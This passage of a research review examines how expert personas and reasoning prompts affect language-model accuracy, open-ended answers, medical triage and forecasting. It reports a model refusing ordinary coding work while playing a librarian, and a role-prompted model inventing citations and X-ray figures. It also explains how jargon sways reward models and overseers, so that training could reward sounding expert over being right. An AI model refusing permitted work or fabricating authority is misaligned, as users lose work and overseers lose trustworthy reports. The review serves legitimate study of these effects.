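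The researchers wrote some expert labels by hand for each task, such as "expert in biology". For the rest, Gemma 2 27B proposed three increasingly specialized experts for each question. A question about Minoan civilization might get a broad expert in history, a focused expert in ancient history and a niche expert in Minoan civilization.

Expert personas either improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the 27 tasks, depending on the model and the form of expert. Llama 3.1 70B did especially well as a focused expert, improving significantly on 10 tasks (37%) and getting significantly worse on none. Gemma 2 27B did badly as a niche expert, getting significantly worse on 22% of the tasks and significantly better on only half as many. Results also varied by subject in similar ways across models. For example, expert personas tended to help in history and to hurt in physics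 and engineering.

In a regression across all models and tasks, the experts tailored to each question produced significant average gains, especially the focused and niche ones. The broad experts and the handwritten labels had small positive effects that were not significant. These results are the most favorable evidence for expert personas in the three studies. However, a niche label such as "expert in elastic collisions" also reveals the topic, as the matched experts' titles did in the experiment by Salewski and colleagues.

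Some personas came close to being instructions for solving the task. In one task, the model reads a passage that contradicts a known fact and must answer according to the passage. The researchers gave Gemma a sample persona to follow when writing experts for this task, describing someone good at applying information from a text "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". In all nine models, expert personas either improved performance on this task or did no harm. Plainer labels, which revealed less about how to solve the task, had no significant average effect.

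The irrelevant details affected performance more than one might expect. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried 12 names from different cultures and six favorite colors. Colors had a significant effect on 14% of the tasks for the smallest Qwen model and 59% for Llama 3.1 70B. The highest share for names was also 59%, for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of these effects lowered performance, by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case.

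The robustness measure probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the worst of 12 names will tend to look bad even if names have no effect. If each name independently had a 2.5% chance of a spurious significant loss, at least one of the 12 would show one on about a quarter of the tasks. But the regression, which averages over names and colors instead of picking the worst, also showed significant losses for both. Bigger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

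Fidelity varied across models and persona attributes. The accuracy of the largest Llama and Gemma models often rose with the persona's education level, with significant positive correlations on 51% to 88% of tasks. Smaller models and all the Qwen models mostly did not show this pattern. Most correlations between accuracy and the expert's degree of specialization, or how well the expert's field matched the task, were not significant. Separate regressions estimated how much accuracy rose with each step up these scales, and multiplying that estimate by the number of steps gives the total rise over the whole scale.

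| What the persona varies | Number of levels | Gain per level (points) | Lowest to highest (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education, from uneducated to graduate | 6 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Match between field and task | 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Specialization, from broad to niche | 3 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The figure for matching fields is the same 0.4 points that Zheng and colleagues found, with mostly different models and a wider range of tasks. A study with a few hundred questions could easily miss a real effect of that size, which may be why Basil and colleagues saw no benefit from matched experts. The figure also suggests that developers can expect to gain little from naming the right kind of expert.

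Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried to correct the models' behavior by specifying what a persona should change. In one prompt, they told the model to use the persona's expertise and ignore attributes irrelevant to the task. In another, they had the model answer without a persona first and then revise its answer in character. A third prompt combined the two. These prompts generally reduced the advantage of expert personas and did not improve robustness. They reduced the losses from names and colors without hurting the expert personas only in the two largest models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Answering without a persona first also reduced fidelity, probably because the model stuck with its first answer whichever persona it then adopted.

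### Easier to lower than to raise

In all three studies, personas lowered accuracy more readily than they raised it. The contrast is clearest in the Wharton experiment, where expert labels significantly raised accuracy in one of the six models. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the toddler persona lowered it in four. All three low-knowledge personas hurt o4-mini on GPQA Diamond, and Basil and colleagues report that the harm grew with the ignorance a persona implied. In the revised study by Zheng and colleagues, some roles lowered accuracy and none significantly raised it. *Principled Personas* is less one-sided, since tailored experts raised accuracy, but the gains were small next to the worst losses from a name or a color.

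The toddler is a generous comparison, because describing such extreme ignorance amounts to telling the model to get things wrong. The layperson is a fairer opposite to the expert, because that prompt specifies only a lack of special training. The layperson prompt lowered the accuracy of o4-mini on GPQA Diamond and of Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU-Pro, so the asymmetry doesn't depend entirely on personas like the toddler.

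A persona can also lower accuracy for reasons other than the model simulating a less able speaker. Details like a fondness for green, which imply nothing about skill at algebra, lowered accuracy too. Sometimes a persona changes the form of the answer. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* tested poets, comedians and politicians on AQuA, the set of algebra problems in which role-play had helped GPT-3.5. Gemma 2 9B scored 55.5% with its best expert role and 3.9% as a poet. Guessing among AQuA's five options would have scored about 20%, so the poet's score suggests that the scoring program couldn't recognize an answer in most of its responses.

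Low-knowledge personas don't always reduce accuracy either. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) had models take Norwegian reading tests as a typical 10- or 11-year-old, with a reminder that the student might not always answer correctly. They compared the models with 2,359 real pupils in grades 4 to 6. Pupils in the main comparison group got 68.7% of the questions right, while GPT-5.4 got 97.4% as a child and Gemini 3.7 Flash got 98.5%. Older and smaller models still scored about 96%, and scores remained too high when the prompt was in Norwegian.

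These models would presumably have scored close to 100% without the persona, but even if the baseline was perfect, playing a child lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 2.6 points. Unlike in the Wharton tests, the answers were in the text given to the model. The wording also differed, since "typical" describes a child's age and gives little information about what the child gets wrong. Balog and Bakken came closer to the pupils' results when they limited how many statements from the text the model could use to answer.

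### Results from 2026

Most of the models in the three main studies date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Research published in 2026 only partly fills the gap. *A Large-Scale Evaluation* tested 20 models, the newest from the GPT-4.1 family, on seven question sets and reached a more favorable conclusion. A prompt that combined an expert role with step-by-step reasoning beat both a plain prompt and "Let's think step by step" in about two-thirds of cases. But in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), every expert persona lowered scores on MMLU.

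The two-thirds figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers reported only the best-performing role and prompt for each model and test. For most open models, they compared the best of six role prompts (two roles in three positions) with the better of two baselines. If all eight prompts were equally good, a role prompt would still come first about three-quarters of the time. The researchers also didn't test individual comparisons for statistical significance.

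The largest gain, Gemma 3 12B's rise from 23.2% to 67.3% on AQuA, probably came mainly from the role prompt changing how the model presented its answers. With the plain prompt, the model had scored 20.9% on AQuA, about the same as guessing, even though it scored 86.2% on a different set of math word problems. Its low AQuA scores therefore probably reflect unreadable answers more than poor algebra.

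In the same research, six of the models also answered with the expert role alone, without an instruction to reason in steps. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, all six did better than with the plain prompt, by between 0.8 and 4.5 points. On the other two tests there were five gains, six losses and a tie. The researchers had picked the roles because they did well on these same tests, which biases the results in their favor. Still, gains in all six models are consistent with the roles slightly improving recall of facts, by an amount the Wharton experiment could easily have missed.

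*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then their developers' flagships. The models did 12 programming tasks, five times each, either without a persona or as one of three people described in several paragraphs. Two of these people were experienced software engineers. Automated tests checked the code, so the tasks had right answers even though they weren't exam questions.

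Neither engineer persona improved the code. Claude Opus passed 92% of the tests without a persona, 87% as a thorough engineer and 90% as a minimalist one. GPT-5.5 passed 97% without a persona and 96% as either engineer. The baselines were so near the maximum that the experiment could hardly have detected a benefit, and Salomon and colleagues say that it doesn't rule one out. Harder tasks that frontier models still often fail would be a much better test of expert labels.

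Accuracy still had plenty of room to fall, and it did with the third persona, a research librarian named Linnea whose description didn't mention programming. In 55 of 60 responses as Linnea, Claude Opus included a disclaimer, such as saying it was a librarian and not a software developer, and in 12 it wrote no code. Its average score fell to 67%. Without the 12 refusals it would have been about 84%, so most of the loss came from declining the work, much as it did when Gemini 2.5 Flash played an expert in the wrong field. GPT-5.5 wrote no such disclaimers as Linnea and scored 95%. With only 12 tasks, the difference between the two models' losses is uncertain, and it was not statistically significant when Salomon and colleagues allowed for variation between tasks.

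## Expert prompts in open-ended work

Most requests to a chatbot, such as those for emails, plans, explanations and advice, have no answer key or automated tests. A response can be accurate but shallow, or thorough but hard to read. In most of the experiments below, another language model, called a model judge, graded these qualities. Expert personas usually change long answers more than they change exam scores, and graders like many of the changes.

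### Better form, worse recall

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (March 2026), Hu, Rostami and Thomason tested six fairly small open models on exam questions, open-ended questions and harmful requests. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 12 personas, eight of them experts in areas such as math, coding and the humanities. Each persona came in several lengths, from a bare label such as "You are a mathematician" to a description of the expert's skills and habits in about 150 tokens (words or parts of words).

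On MMLU, the exam collection that several earlier experiments used, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the bare labels and 66.3% with the long descriptions. These figures match the results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and are not an average of the six. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell much further, from 68.4% to 46.3%.

Some of this loss probably has little to do with knowledge. Hu and colleagues scored the test by comparing the probabilities each model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and a persona could disturb those without affecting what the model knows. With a "helpful assistant" persona, Llama scored 21.8% on social science, worse than guessing. The researchers used that persona because they had no expert for social science. They write that accuracy fell in all four areas of the exam, but their main results for Qwen show identical scores with and without the science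 and humanities experts. In those results, Qwen lost accuracy only in the two areas where the helpful assistant was used.

The open-ended questions came from MT-Bench, which has 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, graded the answers from 1 to 10. Long expert descriptions raised the smaller Qwen model's scores for writing, role-play, reasoning (by 0.40), extracting information from a text (0.65) and science (0.60). They lowered its scores for the humanities (0.20), math (0.10) and coding (0.65). With only ten questions in each category, a few answers could account for any of these changes. The model's average barely changed, from 7.56 to 7.53. The descriptions lowered Mistral 7B's scores in all eight categories.

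The clearest benefit was on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to trick a model into complying with harmful requests. A long prompt describing the model as a safety monitor raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%, which is 14 more refusals among only 79 prompts. The bare label "You are a safety monitor" produced half of that gain. The long description includes the phrase "maintaining firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content", so it is partly an instruction to refuse. A model, generally the same one that had written the answers, judged which answers were refusals. All the prompts were harmful, so the test couldn't show whether the persona also made the model refuse harmless requests.

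Hu and colleagues attribute the split to when a model learns each ability. It learns facts and basic reasoning during pretraining (the text-prediction stage), and tone, format and refusal during later training to follow instructions. A persona is an instruction, so it should strengthen what the later training taught. They suggest as "a possible explanation" that a persona also triggers an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall.

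Hu and colleagues proposed this account but did not test it directly. Their main evidence is that the models with more training in following system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) lost more accuracy on MMLU and gained more refusals, but those models also differ in many other ways. A direct test would try the same personas on one model at successive stages of its training. The account is also flexible about which abilities belong to which stage. They list reasoning among the abilities that come from pretraining, but when personas raised the reasoning scores, they credited the structured formatting that models learn later. Mistral's losses in writing and role-play don't fit the account.

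PRISM applies a persona only where it seems to help. A model answers questions with and without a persona, then picks the better answer. The persona's answer counts as better only if the model picks it in both orders of presentation. Further training builds the winning behavior into an add-on to the model's weights, and a small switch learns which requests should activate it. PRISM raised Qwen's average on MT-Bench from 7.56 to 7.76 and left its MMLU score unchanged at 71.7%, largely because the switch kept the add-on off for about 94% of the MMLU questions.

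### The same request with and without a role

In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for requests in which real users had assigned a role and then set a task. They wrote two versions of each request that differed only in the role. For example, one user wanted a framework and sample code to detect sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. One version asked the model to approach this "as a data scientist", and the other left those words out. The researchers discarded requests that still hinted at the role or depended on it.

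They then added the same one to three rules to both versions, such as using no commas or writing exactly eight sentences. A program could check these rules without a judge. A large model, Qwen3.5-397B, played the user for up to five rounds of conversation and judged the answers using checklists of yes-or-no questions based on the version without a role. The share of items passed gave a score from 1 to 5.

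The table shows how each score changed when the request included the role. Depth means going beyond a generic explanation, for instance by weighing trade-offs and exceptions. Completeness means that a plan, program or document had all the parts it needed. A lower support score means that responses made a greater number of specific claims, such as statistics or citations, that nothing in the conversation backed up.

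| Model | Depth | Completeness | Support | Rules followed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +0.99 | +0.69 | −0.12 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.92 | +0.63 | −0.08 | −27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +0.98 | +0.63 | 0.00 | −27.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +0.96 | +0.80 | −0.03 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.39 | +0.51 | +0.05 | −20.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.53 | +0.19 | −0.08 | −29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.05 | +0.19 | −0.04 | −30.1 |
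| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.05 | −17.0 |

Depth rose by almost a full point in the Qwen models and by about half as much in GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Llama's small gain was not statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers gained no depth and became slightly less complete. Longer answers account for more than half of the Qwen models' gains. When Ji and colleagues adjusted for length, the gain in depth fell from 0.97 to 0.36 and the gain in completeness from 0.69 to 0.21.

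All eight models broke the added rules more often when they had a role, by 17 to 30 points. One user asked for a search pattern to find mentions of a 13th-month salary in German, and wanted no commas in the response. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern. With the role, it added an introduction and notes that contained four commas, the first right after "As an analyst". Compliance fell most for rules about the body of the text, such as its length or forbidden words. Adjusting for length made almost no difference to this drop.

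The gains in depth may depend partly on the broken rules. The judge was told to ignore such violations when scoring depth, so an answer that exceeded a length limit could earn credit for the extra material. The sepsis request had a limit of eight sentences. Without the role, the model outlined a generic prediction program. When prompted as a data scientist, it warned that the large amounts of fluid usually given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury, and its depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2. The model evidently had this knowledge and left it out by default. This looks like unused ability that multiple-choice exams miss, although the answer without the role may have been shallow only because the user had asked for a short one.

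Unsupported detail changed much less. Ji and colleagues report direct comparisons for six of the models, in which the judge rated the answer with the role as better supported only 22% to 36% of the time. But in the Qwen family the difference in scores disappeared after the adjustment for length, which suggests that longer answers have more room for unsupported claims. Nobody looked the claims up, so some of them may have been true.

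### Fields and questions where a role helps

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions covering 38 expert roles in six fields. It answered each question with no role, with a generic label such as "You are an expert economist", and with more detailed roles that an automated search had matched to the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The table shows the scores for four of them and the average of all six, using the better of two methods for matching roles to questions.

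| Quality | No role | Expert label | Matched role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Average of all six | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The label alone produced about two-thirds of the gain in depth and didn't change the judge's accuracy ratings. The averages are nearly equal because the gains in depth roughly offset the losses in clarity, so whether a role helps depends on how much the user values each.

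Matched roles scored slightly higher than no role on the 850 questions that asked for advice (4.40 against 4.38), but lower on the 284 that asked for an explanation (4.32 against 4.44). They did better in medicine and psychology, while the plain model did better in finance, law, science and technology. Xiao and colleagues suggest that caution and structure help someone with chest pain, whereas plain language helps someone who wants to know how interest rates affect inflation. They attribute the gains in depth largely to style. All these differences are small, and the scores come from a single model judge.

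Medicine also has cases with right answers. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested five medical models on whether a patient should stay home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. Telling the models that they were emergency physicians or nurses raised accuracy by up to 20 points on 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke. On 201 routine cases, the same personas often lowered accuracy by around 10 points.

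The personas also made the models recommend emergency care more often. That alone would raise accuracy where most patients need emergency care and lower it where most do not, even if the models were no better at identifying which patients need it. Someone who tested the personas only on stroke patients could easily conclude that they improved the models' judgment, when they had mainly made the models more likely to recommend emergency care.

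### Sounding expert and being correct

Expert writing is recognizable by its technical terms, exact figures, citations and methodical layout. A persona can add these features without making an answer more likely to be correct. When Hu and colleagues asked Mistral for the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice, it correctly answered 35/36, since only a pair of ones totals less than 3. With the math persona, it added 3 and 6 and reported that nine outcomes total less than 3.

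Mistral was also a poor judge of such answers. In an early version of PRISM, it rated answers to practice questions one at a time, and it rated the math persona's answer higher than the plain one in 68 of 100 comparisons. But on MT-Bench, which a larger model graded, the same persona lowered Mistral's math score from 9.05 to 6.10. The questions were different, so the results aren't exactly comparable, but Hu and colleagues concluded that Mistral was giving high ratings to long, step-by-step answers whether or not they were right. They switched to the two-way comparisons described above.

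Ji and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a user asked for a medical case study of a woman with hip and spine problems, with references to relevant images. Without a role, the model declined, partly because the images did not exist. When given the role of a medical researcher, it supplied exact joint angles from X-rays, a journal article by "Smith" and "Doe", and the approval of a hospital's "Chief of Orthotic Engineering". Its score for support fell from 5.0 to 2.6, but its score for depth rose from 1.0 to 5.0, the maximum.

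Model judges agree more about signs of expertise than about correctness. Ji and colleagues had four models score the same 200 pairs of answers, all written by the largest Qwen model, with one answer in each pair written under a role prompt and the other without one. All four judges scored the role-prompted answers higher for depth and completeness. For factual correctness, Qwen and Gemini slightly favored the role-prompted answers, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 slightly favored the others. The higher depth scores are therefore not evidence that the role prompts improved accuracy. Three human annotators mostly agreed with the Qwen judge about depth, but they used the same checklists, so they could also have given credit for mistakes that sounded impressive.

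Marks of expertise, such as jargon, can also sway a grader directly. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to add jargon, for example by changing "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" to "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". They tested reward models, which learn to predict human preferences and stand in for the human overseer during training. The reward models disagreed with most human graders on more than half of the pairs, and they favored jargon more than people did. In a sample of the human choices used to train them, people had picked the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had it, so training may have amplified a slight human preference into a strong one.

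Even labeling an answer as an expert's can have this effect. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that this label shifted GPT-4o's verdicts toward the answer, and that model judges rarely mentioned such labels in their explanations. Human graders have related weaknesses. According to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people became worse at noticing errors as answers became more fluent. Specialists may struggle too. When Abdullahi and colleagues asked three clinicians to compare the models' reasoning about patients, the clinicians had low confidence in 95.9% of their responses.

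A rough calculation shows how badly this could mislead an overseer. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with or without an expert persona, and that its errors in the two cases are independent. The overseer notices any given error half the time, and otherwise prefers the answer that sounds more expert. The plain answer then wins only if the overseer notices an error in the persona's answer and sees none in the plain one. The probability of that is

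$$0.2 \times 0.5 \times (0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5) = 0.09$$

The persona therefore wins 91% of the comparisons, although it does not make the model more accurate. If it lowered the model's accuracy to 70%, it would still win 86.5%.

Training on these choices would reward the model for sounding like an expert on every question, but for being right only on questions where the overseer could catch a mistake. Replacing the overseer with a simulated expert would not help if jargon and citations swayed the simulated expert's choices just as much.

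## Prompts to think carefully

An expert label describes who is answering, but a prompt can also describe how to answer, for instance by telling the model to write out its steps or list the arguments against its answer. If careful people judge well mainly because of what they do, a prompt like "You are a careful thinker" leaves the model to infer what to do.

### Why writing out the steps can help

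A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. GPT-3 got 1241 × 123 wrong by a factor of ten. A model that answers this problem immediately has to compute the whole product while writing a handful of tokens. Writing the partial products 124,100, 24,820 and 3,723 first splits the work into three easier problems, and the model can read those results back when it adds them up to 152,643.

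Calling the model a careful thinker adds no written steps if it still answers immediately. The label can only make some answers more likely. In the earlier example of a model that simulates laypeople and experts, even a perfect expert cue could only raise accuracy to the simulated experts' 90%. Written steps could raise it further, because they let the simulated expert work through the problem. A label may still help indirectly by getting the model to write more, as the teacher role did for GPT-3.5.

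Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that having a model write out its steps can make it much more accurate. They tested text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, on multi-step arithmetic word problems. In the baseline, they began the model's answer with words such as "The answer is", so it gave a number straight away, and it got 17.7% right. Beginning the answer with "Let's think step by step" instead led the model to write out its working and raised accuracy to 78.7%. On GSM8K, a set of harder grade-school problems, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

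The exact wording also mattered. On the first set of problems, "Let's think" scored 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, about the same as the plain prompt. "Let's think like a detective step by step" scored 70.3%, eight points lower than the same prompt without the persona. The persona may not have caused the drop, because "Let's be realistic and think step by step" did about as badly.

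Written steps help much less outside math. In the same experiments, accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 68.8% to 64.6% with written steps. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compared step-by-step answers with direct ones for 14 models on 20 sets of questions, and found large gains mainly in math and logic. On the MMLU exam questions, the steps made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Judging whether a plan is safe often involves little calculation, so written steps would probably help an overseer less than they help with arithmetic.

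### When the procedure becomes a habit

Developers have since trained models on many worked solutions, and many models now write out their steps without being asked. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured what the step-by-step phrase still adds on GSM8K. It raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, from 67.3% to 81.4%. For two models with more training in math, Mathstral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, it added only 2.3 points each, from baselines of 83.8% and 88.6%. The phrase also removed a smaller share of their errors (14% for Mathstral and 20% for Qwen, compared with 43% for Llama), so having fewer errors left to fix doesn't fully explain their smaller gains.

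The order matters because steps written after the answer can't help the model find it. In one example, Llama was asked how much water was in a mixture of fruit drinks. It answered 16 liters, worked through the problem, reached the correct figure of 15, and then reasoned its way back to 16.

More detailed guidance can lower accuracy. When Pushkin and colleagues showed Mathstral worked examples from the test's training set, its best accuracy was 74.2%, almost ten points below its score with no guidance. They think copying the examples' style and format interfered with the model's math. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that adding worked examples to the plain step-by-step instruction did not improve the results of recent strong models, even when the examples used answers from more advanced models.

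Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) show in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that written reasoning still matters a lot, despite the shrinking gains. They compared step-by-step answers with two kinds of direct answer. For one, they asked the model for only the final answer. For the other, they began the answer for the model and cut it off after 16 tokens, which left no room for reasoning.

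Their most accurate model was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its built-in reasoning switched off. On 398 competition math problems, the step-by-step prompt beat requesting a direct answer by 2.7 points and forcing one by 16.0. Qwen4-Max had often ignored the request for the answer alone, writing more than 16 tokens on 79% of questions. A model judge read 80 of its long answers to math questions and found reasoning in every one. The step-by-step prompt added little to the requested direct answers because the model was already reasoning in most of them.

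Ariel and colleagues also reworded the request for a direct answer in several ways and gave it to 29 open models. Some wordings led a model to write long answers more often. Wherever the share of long answers varied substantially between wordings, the model's accuracy rose with that share. But when the models had no room to write, accuracy stayed between 23% and 25% whichever wording they saw. This is good evidence that the wording helped by getting models to write out steps, although cutting a model off can also change its answers in other ways.

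### Forecasting events that nobody knew about

Forecasting is a better test of judgment than arithmetic. If a question is about an event that happened after a model's training data ended, none of the people who wrote the data knew the answer. Researchers can score the model against what happened instead of against an expert's opinion, so in principle they could detect a judge better than anyone who wrote the data. They also know a fair amount about how good forecasters work. Superforecasters, people who have repeatedly predicted events more accurately than others, tend to start from base rates (how often similar events have happened), look for contrary evidence, and revise their estimates in small steps.

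In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompts could get models to do the same. The team included Philip Tetlock, whose work made superforecasters well known. The researchers gave 100 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. All the questions resolved in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended. One was whether the social network X would declare bankruptcy that year. The control prompt was only a request for a probability, and 37 other prompts added to it or changed it.

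They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared error:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227, which is only slightly better.

The table shows how much some of the prompts changed the score compared with the control. A negative number means forecasts became more accurate. The long superforecaster persona and the odds prompt come from a second experiment, which used the same questions and also included OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini.

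| Prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate, then adjust | −0.011 |
| Explain your reasoning step by step | −0.011 |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 |
| Imagine that the event has happened, then that it hasn't, and explain each | −0.008 |
| Superforecaster persona, long | −0.002 |
| Superforecaster persona, short | −0.001 |
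| Be cautious of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| "This is very important to my career" | +0.004 |
| Estimate odds given several related statements | +0.023 |
| Update a prior by Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose five answers, evaluate them, pick the best | +0.033 |

The short persona told the model it was "a highly accurate superforecaster, known for making well-calibrated predictions". This made no measurable difference. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) similarly found that removing detailed descriptions of the forecaster changed GPT-4o's typical error in forecasting economic statistics by 0.01 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

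Procedures look better in the table, but the evidence for them is weak. An improvement of 0.011 is roughly the difference between a forecaster who says 70% and is right 70% of the time and one who says 73% and is right 73% of the time. In the main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and models, no prompt significantly improved accuracy after a correction for the number of prompts tested. Schoenegger and colleagues seem to have applied this correction twice. They list an uncorrected p-value of 0.13 for the best prompt, but the test statistic implies 0.01. One correction raises that to 0.13, which is still not significant. A simpler analysis did find significant gains from three prompts, including the base-rate and frequency ones, but it treated the forecasts as independent even though they concerned the same 100 questions.

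The source of any gains is also unclear. A general instruction to reason step by step helped as much as starting from base rates, so the models may have benefited just from writing something before giving a number. In the second experiment, a prompt that combined both instructions made no difference. The long superforecaster persona is also some evidence against the view that procedures are what matter. It told the model to find comparison classes, start from base rates, list the strongest arguments on each side and avoid over-adjusting, but it helped hardly more than the bare label.

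The harm is much clearer for the Bayesian prompt and the prompt to pick the best of five answers, which both made forecasts significantly worse. Like the base-rate prompt, the Bayesian prompt starts from historical data, but it also requires a new estimate after each piece of information. The models had no access to news, so they had to think of the evidence themselves. Their forecasts under this prompt were on average 19.9 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 under the control prompt. Excess confidence can't be the whole explanation, because step-by-step reasoning also moved forecasts well away from 50% but didn't make them worse. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the reasoning behind it.

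The second experiment tested combinations of prompts that had done well, along with others from AI companies and published research. The combinations had an advantage because the experiment reused the same questions, but none of the 18 prompts significantly improved accuracy. The only significant effect came from the odds prompt, written by human superforecasters, which reduced accuracy. The results were similar when o1 and o1-mini were included, although these models already write out hidden reasoning before they answer.

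The questions left little room for improvement. Some were about whether the temperature at a French weather station, or an interest rate, would be higher a week later. Without recent information, even a superforecaster would struggle to do much better than 50% on such questions.

### Forecasting prompts in 2026

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used models that did more reasoning and asked a different kind of question. Six models, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra, read plans for economics experiments and predicted the results, which researchers published only after the models' training data ended. Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a rule that predicts the average result of the other experiments.

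Vivalt also tried prompts that asked the models to consider either a reference class of earlier research or several scenarios. Neither prompt consistently improved accuracy. The models already reasoned at length before answering, so they may have been doing something similar by default, though the experiment doesn't show this. On the most recent experiments, allowing less reasoning increased the squared error of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 9% but made no significant difference to the other models tested.

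Vivalt cites a July 2026 report in which the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI models had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the collection from which Schoenegger and colleagues drew their questions. The superforecaster persona might therefore describe a forecaster no better than such a model already is.

Builders of forecasting bots have had similar experiences with elaborate procedures. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 prizewinners from a tournament for such bots. The organizers' template told each bot to act as a "professional forecaster", gather news, and combine several forecasts. Many builders added methods from human forecasting but often dropped them because they didn't help enough. The builder of one of the best bots said that "complexity is unintuitively bad", and a bot that combined 54 predictions based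 on low, middle and high scenarios was among the less competitive in the group.

That builder put the effort into research instead. To forecast how many cities a website would list, the bot counted 29 dots on an image of the page, saw that the page dated from 2022, and found that its author had changed jobs at about the time the updates stopped. The bot concluded that a new update was unlikely and gave 29 a 90% probability. Interviews with winners can't establish what caused their success, but this procedure brought in new facts, an advantage that the prompts in the 2025 experiments lacked.

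### Describing how a better judge works

In a prompt for a simulated overseer, describing how a better judge works can matter more than saying the judge is better. The arithmetic results support this most strongly, and the forecasting results only slightly. Following a procedure might even let the model outperform the people in its training data. In the vault example, a prompt could tell the model to check the camera for all hundred software weaknesses, which few human observers would have the patience to do.

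Developers also have to choose a procedure that the model can carry out well. Bayesian updating is sound in theory, and superforecasters wrote the odds prompt, yet both made the models worse. Developers would therefore need to test a judging procedure on cases where they can check the answer before relying on it elsewhere.

Once training has made a model follow a good procedure by default, asking for that procedure adds little. An experiment that compares prompts on such a model may then find almost no difference between them, even if careful reasoning accounts for much of the model's accuracy.

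## Fine-tuning a model to answer truthfully

Fine-tuning can show a model hundreds of answers from the kind of speaker it should imitate, while an expert label gives it only a word or two. Choi and Li's experiment suggested that giving a model examples of a persona works better than naming it. If truthful people have something in common that a model can detect, training it on their answers to a few hundred questions might make it more truthful about everything else.

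### Truthfulness as a property of the speaker

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) starts from the finding that researchers can often tell whether a statement is true from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading. This is surprising because nobody marked the training text as true or false, and one would expect a program that predicts text to repeat whatever people say most often, true or not.

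Joshi and colleagues suggest that this is possible because truthful sources resemble each other. No source is right about everything, but the BBC and the New York Times agree on many facts and write in a similar style, while InfoWars, a conspiracy site, differs from both. A model that groups similar sources together can predict their text better. It could then represent truthfulness as a property of the speaker, and predict that someone who is right about vaccines will be right about economics too. In the mixture formula from the first section, truthful speakers would be one value of s. Joshi and colleagues also hypothesize that this only works if the truthful sources in the training data share features.

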